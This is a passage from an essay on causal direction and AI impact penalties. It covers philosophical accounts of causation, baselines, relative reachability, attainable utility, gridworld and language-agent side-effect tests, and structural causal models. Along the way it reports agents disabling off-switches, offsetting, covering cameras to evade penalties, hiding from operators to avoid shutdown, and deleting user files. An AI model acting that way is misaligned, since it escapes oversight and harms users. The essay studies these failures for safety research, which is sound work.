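Huw Price explains this difference from the perspective of someone making a decision. According to *Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism* (Milburn and Shrapnel, 2020), Price holds that B is an effect of A if and only if, from an agent's perspective, doing A is a means of bringing about B. He calls this perspective a mix of "knowledge, ignorance and practical ability". We know about the past, don't yet know what we will do, and can affect some of what follows.

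Price credits the philosopher Frank Ramsey with seeing how this separates causation from correlation. We ignore some of the evidence that the correlations would otherwise provide, and we don't have to add anything to them. Someone deciding whether to lift the vase can't treat the decision as evidence about which order came in. Without that evidence, the probability of a heavy load is 0.5 whatever they decide, just as it is under do(A).

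Price thinks causal direction is relative to an agent. He defends this by imagining a part of the universe where the thermodynamic direction is the reverse of ours. Agents there would remember what we call the future and deliberate about what we call the past. They would see causes and effects the other way round, and Price thinks neither they nor we would be mistaken.

*The fate of causal structure under time reversal* rejects this conclusion and disputes Price's assumption that a universe with falling entropy needs no more fine-tuning than ours. One of its reasons, which it credits to Farr, is that data satisfying the causal Markov assumption for one set of causal arrows generally won't satisfy it for the reversed arrows. For example, the battery and the order both affect the lift, and they are independent of each other. If we reverse the arrows, the lift becomes a common cause of both,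 which would normally make them dependent.

This objection is strongest when two agents look at the same records. The battery and the order are still independent even if one agent remembers events in reverse. The objection is weaker if each agent considers only its own part of the universe, since the statistical patterns there might also be reversed.

### A machine with a standpoint

Another objection to Price is that if causation depends on a human point of view, it seems too subjective to describe what happened long before anyone deliberated, such as stars burning and cliffs eroding. Woodward makes a similar complaint about older theories that define causes as ways for people to manipulate things. He argues that a manipulation matters because of its causal features, not because a person carries it out.

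Milburn and Shrapnel reply by describing a causal agent as a physical machine, which needn't be human or even alive. It has sensors, actuators that act on its surroundings, a memory that records what the sensors and actuators have done, and a learning system that finds relations between those records. It is a limited system with a boundary, and an outside supply of low-entropy energy keeps it far from equilibrium. Without that supply, noise would make its sensors, actuators and memory unreliable.

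Causal direction comes from a physical difference between sensors and actuators. The world does work on a sensor, while an actuator does work on the world. Before use, a sensor is therefore usually in its lower-energy state and an actuator in its higher-energy state. If time were reversed, they would swap roles. For the machine, causes are what its actuators do and effects are what its sensors then detect.

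In the simplest example, a machine fires particles towards a barrier. High-energy particles pass over it, while low-energy ones bounce back and trigger a sensor. The machine receives a reward for each returning particle. At first it fires both kinds equally often, but it gradually learns to fire mostly low-energy ones. An outside observer who can't see the machine's records sees only that it has begun to give off less heat, but with access to them, the observer would see that it had learned how to bring about a result.

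They also estimate how much experience such learning takes. Suppose the machine has two switches and a sensor, each with two settings. There are 16 possible rules that link the switches to the sensor. The machine needs at least

N = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + ln 16)

trials, where ε is the error rate we are willing to accept in the rule and δ is the chance that the rule is worse than that. If both are 5%, this comes to 116 trials.

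Milburn and Shrapnel's account answers the objection that causation depends on human beings, since their machine's records are physical. But the causal relations they describe are still relations between one machine's records. If a robot has no sensor that can detect a vase, its records contain no relation between its movements and the vase breaking. This may be a reasonable account of what the robot can learn about causes, but it leaves out damage that the robot causes and cannot detect.

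The machine also learns from choices it can make at random. A warehouse robot that usually follows orders would find lifts and heavy loads linked in its records, and it could not tell from the difference between sensors and actuators that the order explains both. Milburn and Shrapnel acknowledge, crediting Price, that their model is too simple to account for an agent that deliberates about its own actions. This omission is important because, in Price's account, deliberation removes the false link between lift and load.

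### Two routes from thermodynamics

The physicist Carlo Rovelli combines the physical and agent-based answers. In *How causation is rooted into thermodynamics* (2022), he considers a stone that falls into a calm pond and makes waves, and asks what would have happened without the stone. If we keep the past the same, the pond stays calm. If we keep the future the same, waves must spread out from a point that nothing hit, so the water must already have been moving in a peculiar way. The laws of mechanics allow both histories, but only the first fits a world in which disturbed ponds settle down.

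A stone falling into a pond has far more energy than the average water molecule has from its random motion. Some of that energy spreads through the pond as waves, which then dissipate as heat. The effect therefore follows the cause as the system moves towards equilibrium. If the stone had no more energy than a typical molecule, its arrival would make no detectable difference, and Rovelli thinks there would be no causal direction.

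He also finds no direction in the exact mechanics of a collision between two stones. We could say that without the collision the stones would have kept their earlier velocities, or that they would always have had their later ones. We choose the first description because we are agents who remember the past and act on the future. So thermodynamics gives causation a direction both by making some processes run one way and by producing agents who see even reversible processes as running that way too.

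In *Agency in Physics*, Rovelli (2020) explains how a physical system can count as free to choose. Treating something as an agent means ignoring the physical links that led to its action, just as an intervention on a variable disregards its usual causes. A meteorite hitting the Moon is an agent in this weak sense if we only care about the crater. A person is an agent in a stronger sense, because the internal processes that lead to a choice are too complex for us to reconstruct.

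Choosing also depends on thermodynamics. A choice between N options creates log₂ N bits of information. Rovelli argues that this requires an increase in entropy, and that choosing is therefore possible only in the direction in which entropy rises. In his illustrative model, a hot object occasionally passes heat to one of several colder ones, and this counts as choosing between them. Because a choice of this kind requires so little physics, a designer can't use the model to determine which physical systems are agents whose effects deserve a penalty.

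Rovelli's main argument for tracing causation to thermodynamics is that nothing else in physics distinguishes past from future. If so, even the fork asymmetry must ultimately depend on the low-entropy past. But this explains only why effects come after causes. It doesn't explain why the vase's state is an effect of the lift but the load isn't, since both come later and entropy rises throughout. Rovelli relies on interventions to explain that, much as Pearl does. He calls the resulting direction approximate and perspectival, because entropy depends on a large-scale description of the world and agents are interested in the variables they can observe and act on.

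### Naming the robot's effects

These accounts suggest a definition that an impact penalty could use. We hold fixed the low-entropy beginning and the large-scale state of everything outside the robot at the moment it acts. We change only the robot's action and count as effects the outcomes whose probabilities change. The vase and the log count as effects, but the load doesn't, because the crew already has its copy of the order. The order doesn't count either, if enough traces of it exist outside the robot.

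The designer can make sure of that by having the dispatcher keep a copy of every order. A simpler safeguard is never to penalize the robot for anything that happened before it acted. This brings back the time rule, but now with an explanation of why it works so well. The rule still doesn't settle whether the action affects events that happen at the same moment. The definition treats them all as unaffected, but only because we chose to hold them fixed.

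The penalty also depends on where we draw the boundary between the robot and its surroundings. Suppose the only copy of the order is in the robot's memory. If we count the memory as part of the robot, a different action might come with a different stored order, and the false penalty returns. If we count it as part of the surroundings, we must imagine the robot disobeying the order it has stored, and the penalty disappears. Milburn and Shrapnel allow the second choice, since they think parts inside a machine are sometimes best treated as belonging to its environment. They regard the boundary as objective once the relevant scales of energy, space and time are chosen, but the designer still has to choose those scales.

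A designer also has to decide how much influence is enough to count. Kutach notes that a person's gravity very weakly influences Jupiter's motion, so a robot's would too. A penalty that counted every difference would include changes in Jupiter's motion among the robot's effects. Ignoring weak influences solves this problem, but not the problem of chaotic effects, which start small and grow.

Finally, the designer has to specify whose description of the world the penalty uses. Using the agent's own would be a mistake, although Price's account and Milburn and Shrapnel's machine both suggest it. A robot penalized only for changes in its own sensor records could reduce its penalty by covering its camera.

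## How impact penalties compare the world with a baseline

The impact penalties that researchers have tested on agents use much less theory than the accounts above. The designer computes a baseline state, usually by simulation, and uses a deviation measure to compare the actual state with it. Krakovna and colleagues treated the baseline and the deviation measure as separate choices because each can fail in different ways.

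### Three baselines

They compared three baselines for the state at time t:

- The starting state, s_0, is the state in which the agent began.
- The inaction baseline, s_t^(0), is the state at time t if the agent had done nothing since the start.
- The stepwise inaction baseline, s_t^(t−1), is the state at time t if the agent had acted as it did up to time t − 1 and then done nothing for one step.

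In a small version of the conveyor belt example, the vase is on the belt, on a shelf or broken. At each step, the robot can do nothing, lift the vase from the belt to the shelf, or put it back. A vase left on the belt for a step falls off and breaks. The vase starts on the belt, and the robot lifts it at the first step and then does nothing. At step 5, the vase is on the belt in the starting-state baseline, broken in the inaction baseline, and on the shelf in the stepwise baseline.

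### Relative reachability

A simple deviation measure is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max E[γ^N]

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to reach y, γ is a discount between 0 and 1, and the maximum is over everything the agent could do. With γ = 0.9, the three states have these reachabilities:

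| From | To belt | To shelf | To broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belt | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Shelf | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Broken | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The unreachability measure is 1 − R(s; s′), where s is the actual state and s′ the baseline. It reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent can't get back, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Relative reachability avoids this by averaging over all the states that have become harder to reach:

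d_RR(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_x max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

|S| is the number of states, and the sum runs over every state x. Suppose the robot has lifted the vase and the baseline is the broken vase. The belt and the shelf are easier to reach than they would be from the baseline, which adds nothing to the penalty. The broken state is harder to reach, at 0.81 instead of 1, so the penalty is 0.19/3, or about 0.063.

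| What the robot does | Result | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: nothing | Broken | 0.633 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 1: lifts the vase | Shelf | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Step 2: leaves it on the shelf | Shelf | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0 |
| Step 2: puts it back | Belt | 0 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Step 3, after putting it back: nothing | Broken | 0.633 | 0 | 0 |

When the baseline is the starting state, the robot receives a penalty of 0.633 at every step for a vase it never touched. This gives it a reason to save the vase, just as the agent in the sushi restaurant had a reason to take the customer's dish. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

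The inaction baseline removes the penalty for doing nothing but creates another problem. Suppose the robot earns a reward for lifting the vase, and the episode lasts 20 steps. In the inaction baseline the vase stays broken throughout, so keeping it on the shelf adds a penalty of 0.063 at each step, or 1.27 in total with β = 1. If the robot puts the vase back and lets it break, the total falls to about 0.10. The robot can therefore reduce its penalty by letting the vase break after collecting the reward, which is called offsetting.

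With the stepwise baseline, the robot is penalized once for lifting the vase and is not penalized for then leaving it on the shelf. Offsetting also disappears under the inaction baseline if γ = 1, because lifting the vase is reversible and so makes no state unreachable.

### Attainable utility

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure an agent's options by the rewards it could earn instead of the states it could reach. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which the agent isn't trying to maximize. Q_i(s, a) is the largest discounted total of reward i that the agent could collect after taking action a in state s, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. Then

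penalty(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

scale(s) = Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅)

and the agent's total reward is its task reward minus λ × penalty / scale. The weight λ plays the part of β. Dividing by the scale keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards. The method is called attainable utility preservation.

Suppose there are two auxiliary rewards. One pays 1 for every step at which the vase is intact, and the other pays 1 for every step at which it is broken. With a discount of 0.9, a payment of 1 at every step forever is worth 10. At the first step, the robot's prospects are:

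| Auxiliary reward | If it lifts the vase | If it does nothing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase intact | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Vase broken | 7.29 | 9 | 1.71 |

The penalty is 10.71 and the scale is 10. With λ = 0.67, the default in the experiments, lifting the vase costs about 0.72.

Most of that penalty comes from something the robot has gained, the ability to keep an intact vase. Relative reachability ignores gains. Turner and colleagues count them because an agent that hides from its operators to avoid being switched off keeps options it would otherwise lose, so a penalty on losses alone does not discourage hiding. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a penalty on gains also discourages improvements that people want.

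Turner and colleagues reason that arbitrary rewards can protect what is valuable because many goals depend on the same things. Spilled paint, for example, gets in the way of every goal that needs a clean floor, including goals nobody has written down. In one of their tests, five randomly generated reward functions were enough to stop an agent from pushing a crate into a corner.

### Simulating what comes next

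The stepwise baseline can miss delayed harm. In the three-state example, the penalty for putting the vase back is only 0.033, because the vase is still intact and the robot could still rescue it. The vase breaks one step later, but it would also have broken if the robot had done nothing at that step, so the robot is never penalized for the breakage. Attainable utility has the same problem. Putting the vase back leaves the "intact" prospects at 10 and changes the "broken" prospects by only 0.81.

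The solution is to simulate inaction from both states and compare what follows. Krakovna and colleagues call these simulations inaction rollouts. If the robot puts the vase back and then does nothing, the vase breaks. If it leaves the vase on the shelf and does nothing, the vase stays there. They average the reachabilities along each rollout, giving the state k steps ahead a weight of (1 − γ)γ^k. With γ = 0.9 again:

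| Average reachability along the rollout | Belt | Shelf | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| After putting the vase back | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| After leaving it on the shelf | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 |

Putting the vase back now costs (0.8 + 0.91)/3 = 0.57, about 17 times as much as before.

Turner and colleagues give an example with an even wider gap. An agent will be switched off unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step it stays on. With their discount of 0.996, staying on forever has a value of 250. Disabling the switch at once preserves all of this value, but doing nothing for one step preserves 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore 1 when it should be about 250. In their version, the agent compares the two rollouts at a single later step, which is simple but misses anything that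 happens afterwards.

### The gridworld tests

Krakovna and colleagues tested these choices by training simple learning agents for 10,000 episodes each in grids of a few squares. In the sushi restaurant, agents with the starting-state baseline took the dish off the belt if they used relative reachability or attainable utility. Agents with either inaction baseline left it alone. Agents that used unreachability with the starting-state baseline also left it alone, but only because they couldn't return to the starting state whatever they did, so their penalty was always 1 and didn't affect their choices.

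In the vase test, agents with the inaction baseline put the vase back on the belt and let it break, with some exceptions such as those using undiscounted relative reachability. Agents with the stepwise baseline never did this. In a third test, a box blocked the agent's way, and the agent could either push it into a corner or take a longer route and push it to a place where it could still be moved. Both pushes were irreversible, so agents penalized for unreachability took the short route under every baseline. Agents penalized using relative reachability or attainable utility took the longer route.

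Turner and colleagues ran five tests. In four of them, the agent had to reach a goal while avoiding a different side effect: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, or stopping a pallet on its way to someone. The fifth was a version of the vase test. They then changed one design choice at a time.

| Penalty | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| None | Crate, person, off-switch |
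| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline with rollouts | None |
| The same, with the starting state as baseline | Off-switch, pallet |
| The same, with the inaction baseline | Vase |
| The same, counting losses only | Off-switch |
| The same, learned without a model and so without rollouts | Off-switch |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Off-switch, vase |

An agent with no penalty passed the vase and pallet tests. Those two failures therefore come from the penalty itself.

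Krakovna and colleagues found that agents with the starting-state baseline left the off-switch alone, but Turner and colleagues found that theirs disabled it. Different penalty weights may explain the disagreement. Turner and colleagues note that their agent would have left the switch alone if the weight, λ, had been above 1, and Krakovna and colleagues tried weights as high as 300.

These experiments, from 2018 and 2019, depended on conditions that real settings rarely offer. Krakovna and colleagues gave each agent a perfect simulator of what would happen if the agent did nothing. They say the exact form of relative reachability, which needs the distance between every pair of states, is impractical for anything much larger than a gridworld. Naiff and Goel's 2023 review, *Low-impact agency*, still described a formal definition of low impact as elusive.

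### When doing nothing is the wrong comparison

Krakovna later changed her mind about the stepwise baseline. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, she described an agent that opens the front door to go out and buy something. Once the door is open, doing nothing leaves it open, which might let burglars in. The stepwise baseline therefore penalizes the agent for closing the door behind it, even though this kind of offsetting is good. The ordinary inaction baseline doesn't penalize it, because in that baseline the door was never opened.

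Krakovna now prefers something closer to the ordinary inaction baseline and relies on the task reward to prevent the bad kind of offsetting. If the robot earned a reward for every step at which the vase is intact, it would have no reason to put the vase back. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, doubted that this would work for larger tasks. An agent that finds a cure for cancer would have to be rewarded for all the good that follows, or the penalty would give it a reason to undo that good. Krakovna agreed that this is hard and had no firm answer.

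"Doing nothing" can also be a poor standard of harmlessness. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. If it did nothing, the car would crash, so it receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Following the road would be a better baseline, but the designer would need a different baseline for each kind of task.

Chance causes a further difficulty. In another of Krakovna's examples, a person has a 10% chance of walking in and eating the sushi. If the penalty's baseline is the average over all days on which the agent does nothing, the sushi disappears with probability 0.1 in the baseline. On a day when the person does eat it, the outcome differs from the baseline by 0.9, so the agent again has a reason to take the sushi away. Krakovna wants to compare each day with the same day without the agent's action. A simulator can do this by reusing the random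 seed, the number from which it generates all its chance events. She doubts that this would work in the real world, which has no seed. The structural causal models in the next section keep the noise terms fixed for the same purpose.

### Side effects of language-model agents

More recent tests of language-model agents check for particular kinds of damage instead of computing a general impact score. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports on 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, that each carried out 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorized. A program then replayed the agent's changes and flagged any that weren't on the list, such as cancelling a whole series of meetings when the user had asked to cancel one.

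The agents made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. Rates for individual models ranged from 5.5% to 25.9%. Many of the unauthorized changes came from ambiguous requests, where the right response was to ask a question and any change counted as unauthorized. Without those requests, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorized change.

This method avoids the problem of causal direction because the log records which changes the agent made. It needs no baseline, and a customer's own edits can never count against the agent. But it also leaves out anything the agent's changes cause other people to do. If an unauthorized email leads a customer to cancel an order, the method counts the email but not the cancellation.

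Coding agents have shown something like interference. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company's earlier coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits a user had made during the task. OpenAI trained the new model with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for not reverting them. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) scored 0.75 for avoiding destructive actions and GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) scored 0.88, according to a copy of the results published by the vendor OwnYourAI.

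The problem persists. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files in "a handful" of cases. Running with full access and no sandbox, the model tried to redirect a variable to a temporary directory and mistakenly wiped the user's home directory. OpenAI has since said that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions in its own browsing and workplace tests.

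### Where the direction comes from

Both inaction baselines require a prediction of what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. This prediction comes from the transition function p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t), which gives the probability of the next state given the current state and action. The designer sets the causal direction by choosing to run this function forward in time.

The same facts about the conveyor belt also let us calculate from the later state to the earlier one. Suppose the vase is broken at step 1. If the robot did nothing at step 0, the vase could have been on the belt then or already broken. If the robot tried to lift it, the vase must already have been broken, since lifting it would have saved it. So if we hold the later state fixed and vary the action, the possible earlier states change. The formulas for relative reachability and attainable utility allow this comparison,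 but the baselines rule it out because they share the actual history until the agent stops acting.

Time also determines which states the penalty compares. The two inaction baselines compare the actual state at time t with another possible state at the same time. The starting-state baseline compares the state at time t with the state at time 0, so it penalizes the agent for any change in between, whatever its cause, which leads to interference.

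The penalty does not require an order of events within a single step. If the vase's new state and the camera's log entry have the same timestamp, the penalty can count both without specifying a causal direction between them.

But running the transition function forwards doesn't guarantee that it describes effects. In a gridworld, the programmer writes the function and the state includes everything relevant, but a warehouse robot would have to estimate the function from records. If the crew loads the belt after the robot moves, and the robot's state description leaves out the work order, the stepwise penalty for lifting wrongly includes the 0.48 for the load, even though the comparison runs forwards in time.

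Random exploration would fix this for the same reason that choosing the robot's action by coin flip would. Turner and colleagues' learning agent explored randomly for its first 4,000 episodes.

### Switching the AI on at random

Armstrong and Levinstein apply randomness to the whole AI instead of to each action. A signal X turns the AI on unless an unstable gas interrupts it, and the penalty compares the world given X with the world given not-X. Armstrong used a similar setup in a 2012 post, *The mathematics of reduced impact*, in which one AI writes the code for another and a random event occasionally erases that code.

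Armstrong and Levinstein don't introduce the gas to separate causes from correlations. They need some chance that the AI stays off, because otherwise the world given not-X would have no defined probabilities. Yet, as noted earlier, a truly random gas also makes conditioning agree with intervening. To see why, let u stand for all the circumstances, other than the switch, that help to determine the outcome W and that the switch doesn't affect. Then

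P(W | X) = Σ_u P(u | X) P(W | X, u)

P(W | do(X)) = Σ_u P(u) P(W | X, u)

The two lines differ only in how they weight the circumstances. If the switch is independent of u, then P(u | X) = P(u), so the two lines are equal.

For example, suppose a foreman turns the warehouse robot on, and the order is 1 on 90% of the shifts when the robot is on and 10% of the shifts when it is off. The false penalty for the load then returns. If instead a random failure keeps the robot off on one shift in a thousand, regardless of the order, the load is heavy with probability 0.5 whether the robot is on or off, so the penalty for the load is zero. The penalty for the order is also zero, even though the calculation doesn't use the fact that the order came first.

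The switch makes it possible to identify effects without relying on time. If nothing influences the switch and it shares no cause with anything else, whatever depends on it must be its effect. The causal direction comes from this independence, which the designer has to secure when building the switch.

This would be easy to get wrong, because Armstrong and Levinstein want the AI to come on almost every time. Suppose the gas blocks one signal in a million, but a power cut stops one in ten thousand. Power cuts then cause about 99% of the cases in which the AI stays off, and the penalty counts working lights as an effect of the AI. They also note that if the AI failed to come on, people would probably try again. The baseline would then soon contain an active AI as well.

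To measure the difference between the two worlds, they propose describing each possible world by a long list of variables, perhaps billions, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of the penalty is

R = max_w |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | not-X)|

where V_w is the list of values in world w. The idea is that an AI couldn't take over the world without disturbing many of these variables.

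The maximum is a poor choice when the list of variables is long. Suppose the warehouse robot follows the usual pattern when it is on, and every vase breaks when it is off. With the vase as the only variable, R is 0.5. If we add the load, R falls to 0.37, because the probability is spread over four combinations instead of two. Adding 20 unrelated coin tosses divides R by about a million. The robot's effect is the same in each case, and if we add up the gaps instead of taking the largest, we get 1 every time. Armstrong and Levinstein accept that softer versions of the maximum could work, and the 2012 post considers a sum.

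They also suggest penalizing an AI according to how easily someone could later tell whether it had been on. One version measures what share of future data, sampled at random, would be needed for the evidence to favour one answer by about ten to one. An AI that reorganized the world would leave traces everywhere, so a small sample would be enough to detect it.

Since one switch controls everything the AI ever does, this is a version of the inaction baseline and creates the same incentive to offset. A designer could instead have random failures occasionally cancel individual actions, which would give a version of the stepwise baseline.

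A penalty on all impact would also prevent the AI from being useful, so Armstrong and Levinstein let it send a message O whose effects are exempt. When the AI is off, another system sends a random message, and the penalty compares the two worlds given the same O. They condition on O deliberately to remove the penalty for the message's effects, in the same way that conditioning on the vase removed the true penalty for the log in the warehouse example.

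But conditioning on the message can undo the benefit of the random switch. Suppose the AI reads the work order and sends "lift" with probability 0.9 if the order is 1 and 0.1 if it is 0. If the AI is on and the message is "lift", the order was 1 with probability 0.9, and the load is heavy with probability 0.74. If the AI is off, the message is random and unrelated to the order, so the load is heavy with probability 0.5. The AI is therefore penalized 0.24 for a load it didn't affect. The gap would disappear if the messages sent while the AI is off depended on the order in the same way. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest replacing the random messages with those of a person or a chatbot, but their reason is that a coherent message would otherwise reveal that the AI was on.

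## How structural causal models assign effects to an agent

The baselines in the previous section compare whole world states or long lists of variables. A structural causal model allows narrower comparisons, such as whether the robot's action changed the log on a particular shift, whether it harmed anyone, or how much of its influence passed through other people. The loosest test needs only a causal graph, while stricter ones also need equations and usually something to compare the action with. All of them rely on causal arrows that the designer has already drawn.

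### Effects that the graph allows

The loosest test counts every descendant of the agent's action as a possible effect. An arrow means only that influence is possible, so the test can rule out a variable as an effect, such as the load in the warehouse, but can't show that an effect occurred.

Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, narrows the list to changes that the agent's goal pushes it to make. He uses causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs that label some variables as the agent's decisions and others as its utilities, the quantities it tries to maximize. The agent has an impact incentive on a variable W, relative to a baseline policy π′, if every optimal policy π gives

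δ(W_π(e), W_π′(e)) > c

for some setting e of the outside noise. W_π(e) is the value that W takes under policy π, δ is a distance between two values, and c is a positive threshold.

Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 if the vase is intact and loses 0.1 for lifting. Its best policy is to always lift. Compared with never lifting, this policy changes both the vase and the log, so the robot has an impact incentive on each, even though the log doesn't affect its reward.

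Carey proves that a graph with a single decision allows an impact incentive on W exactly when W and at least one utility are both descendants of that decision. If W isn't a descendant, no policy can change it. If no utility is a descendant, all policies are as good as the baseline, so the agent has no reason to depart from it. The graph shows only that some set of equations would produce the incentive, and the actual equations may not. An agent can also have an impact without an impact incentive, for example by choosing at random between equally good actions.

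An instrumental control incentive is narrower. The agent has one on W if influencing W helps it gain utility, which requires a path of arrows from the decision through W to a utility. The robot has this incentive for the vase but not for the log. If the designer penalizes changes to the log, the log affects the robot's total reward, so the robot gains an incentive to control it. Carey notes that impact measures create such incentives in general. Here the robot could again reduce its penalty by covering the camera.

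His definition compares the two policies under the same noise. He pictures this as a twin graph, with one copy of the world for each policy. Nobody can observe both copies. A designer could instead compare the probabilities of W under the two policies, which can be measured by experiment, but this can hide real changes. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two vases breaks on each shift, and the robot always swaps them so that the other one breaks. Each vase still breaks half the time, so the probabilities stay the same even though the robot changes what happens to both vases on every shift.

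### Influence along chosen arrows

Sometimes a designer wants to count only part of an action's influence. Suppose that when the robot lifts, its arm blocks the camera on one shift in five, and a blocked camera records the vase as broken. The lift then affects the log both by saving the vase and by blocking the camera.

A path-specific effect measures an action's influence along one causal path. We compute it by passing the change in action only along the arrows in that path, while all other arrows transmit the values they would have had under the comparison action.

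| Vase responds as if the robot | Camera responds as if the robot | Probability that the log reads "intact" |
|---|---|---|
| Did not lift | Did not lift | 0 |
| Lifted | Did not lift | 1 |
| Did not lift | Lifted | 0 |
| Lifted | Lifted | 0.8 |

With no lift as the comparison, the effect through the vase is 1, the effect through the camera is 0, and the total effect is 0.8, so the effects along separate routes needn't add up to the total. They also depend on the starting point. If we start from a lift and switch only the camera's route to "did not lift", the probability rises from 0.8 to 1, so the camera's route makes a difference of 0.2.

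Carey describes how this idea can shape an agent's goal. A system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks might learn to change its users' opinions, because emotional users may be easier to predict. A designer could instead reward it for the clicks its posts would have received if it had not changed users' opinions. Changing opinions would then not increase its reward, though the system may still change them by accident.

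An impact measure would instead give the system a reason to keep users' opinions near their baseline, even when something else is changing them. Carey thinks this is better if the designer worries that political content creators will radicalize users and wants the recommender to resist that. The path-specific goal is better if the designer worries about the recommender manipulating users and doesn't mind if their tastes change for other reasons.

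Whether the graph shows an incentive can also depend on what the modeller treats as the agent. Carey considers a system that learns how much reward each action will eventually bring, then picks the action with the highest estimate. If the whole system is the agent, it has an incentive to influence its future surroundings. If the agent is only the part that picks the action, the same influence is a by-product. The system behaves identically in both cases, so the absence of an incentive in the graph is only weak evidence that the system won't influence its surroundings.

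### What a particular action changed

Incentives concern policies, but a designer may also need to know what a single action changed on one occasion. Corcoll, Mohamed and Vicente (2021) faced this problem in *Did I Do That?*, where they wanted to reward game-playing agents for finding new ways to control their surroundings.

Under a simple rule, an action affects something if any other available action would have led to a different result. But an agent standing beside a box could have pushed it, so under this rule even leaving the box alone affects it. Corcoll and colleagues point out that the agent would then earn a reward for almost every action.

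Comparing the action only with doing nothing also fails here, as it did for the car on the winding road. In the paper's example, a bomb is about to explode near the agent, which will lose health if it stays still or moves left but not if it moves right. If the agent stays still, the rule doesn't attribute the lost health to it, although it could easily have moved right.

Their solution draws on research into how people assign blame. People tend to say that lightning caused a forest fire, not that oxygen did, because oxygen is normally present. Corcoll and colleagues therefore compare what happened with what normally happens, which they define as the average over all the available actions:

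controlled effect of action a = change after a − average change over all actions

Suppose the agent has five actions, and one of them pushes the box one square. The normal change is then 0.2 squares. Pushing has a controlled effect of 0.8, and each other action has an effect of −0.2. Standing beside the box therefore still has a small effect unless a threshold excludes it. Corcoll and colleagues apply such a threshold when they mark which parts of an image the agent controlled.

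The average works less well for the bomb. Corcoll and colleagues say that unchanged health is normal, so an agent that stays still is responsible for the whole loss. But two of the three actions lead to that loss, so if all three have equal weight, the normal change is a loss of two-thirds. Staying still then accounts for only a third of the loss, and moving right counts as a gain of two-thirds. By this measure, the more ways an agent has to cause an injury, the less responsible it is for choosing one of them. They concede that their measure of normality is "far from ideal" and think it should be learned and depend on context.

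In practice, they trained a neural network with two branches. One predicts changes from the current image alone, and the other also receives the action and predicts the remaining changes. To test the network, they hid every part of the image that it didn't attribute to the agent, then had a classifier identify what had changed. The classifier scored 0.78 out of 1 for boxes that the agent pushed and 0.93 for lights that it switched on from a distance. The scores were 0.32 and 0.41 with an earlier method based on predicting the agent's action.

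The network needs data from varied actions, ideally random ones, for the same reason that the warehouse trial needed a coin.

### When a second agent stands ready

Another common test for a single event is whether the outcome would have happened anyway. Suppose one robot pushes a vase off a table while a second robot stands ready to push it if the first doesn't. P is 1 if the first robot pushes, S is 1 if the second does, and B is 1 if the vase breaks. The equations are

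S = 1 − P

B = 1 if P = 1 or S = 1, and 0 otherwise

The first robot pushes and the vase breaks. If it had held back, the second robot would have broken the vase, so by this test the first robot made no difference. If the designer bases both robots' penalties on this test, either one can break the vase without incurring a penalty.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives another example. A military drone can't tell a refugee camp from a nearby rebel camp, whose fighters are about to kill all the refugees, and it bombs the refugee camp by mistake. The drone killed the refugees even though they would have died anyway.

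To deal with such cases, they use a definition of actual causation, meaning causation between particular events, from Halpern's earlier work with Pearl. In their version, X = x rather than x′ causes one outcome rather than another if three conditions hold:

1. X = x and the first outcome both happened.
2. If we change X to x′ while holding some set of other variables at the values they actually had, the second outcome happens instead.
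3. The cause contains no unnecessary parts.

If the set of variables held fixed is empty, the second condition is the ordinary test of whether the outcome would have happened anyway. Allowing a larger set changes the answer for the vase:

| | First robot pushes | Second robot pushes | Vase breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Yes | No | Yes |
| First robot holds back | No | Yes | Yes |
| First robot holds back, second robot's action held fixed | No | No | No |

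The second robot didn't actually push, so we may hold that fact fixed. The vase then survives if the first robot doesn't push, which makes the first robot's push a cause of the breakage. The same reasoning works for the drone if we hold fixed that the rebels didn't kill the refugees.

This definition needs a detailed model. If the designer leaves the second robot out of the model, the vase breaks whatever value P takes, so the graph has no arrow from the push to the vase, and the vase isn't a descendant of the robot's action. Both the strict test and the loosest one can therefore miss an effect when the graph has too few variables.

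The modeller sets the causal direction by choosing which variable each equation determines. In Beckers and colleagues' framework, an arrow runs from X to Y if changing X can change the value that Y's equation gives.

Actual causation may not be the right test for an impact penalty. Suppose a robot knocks a vase off the conveyor belt just before it would have fallen off the end. The robot counts as the cause of the breakage if we hold fixed that the vase didn't reach the end, which seems right for assigning blame. But a designer who only wants the future to stay much as it would have been without the robot could reasonably ignore a vase that was about to break.

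### Harm compared with a default

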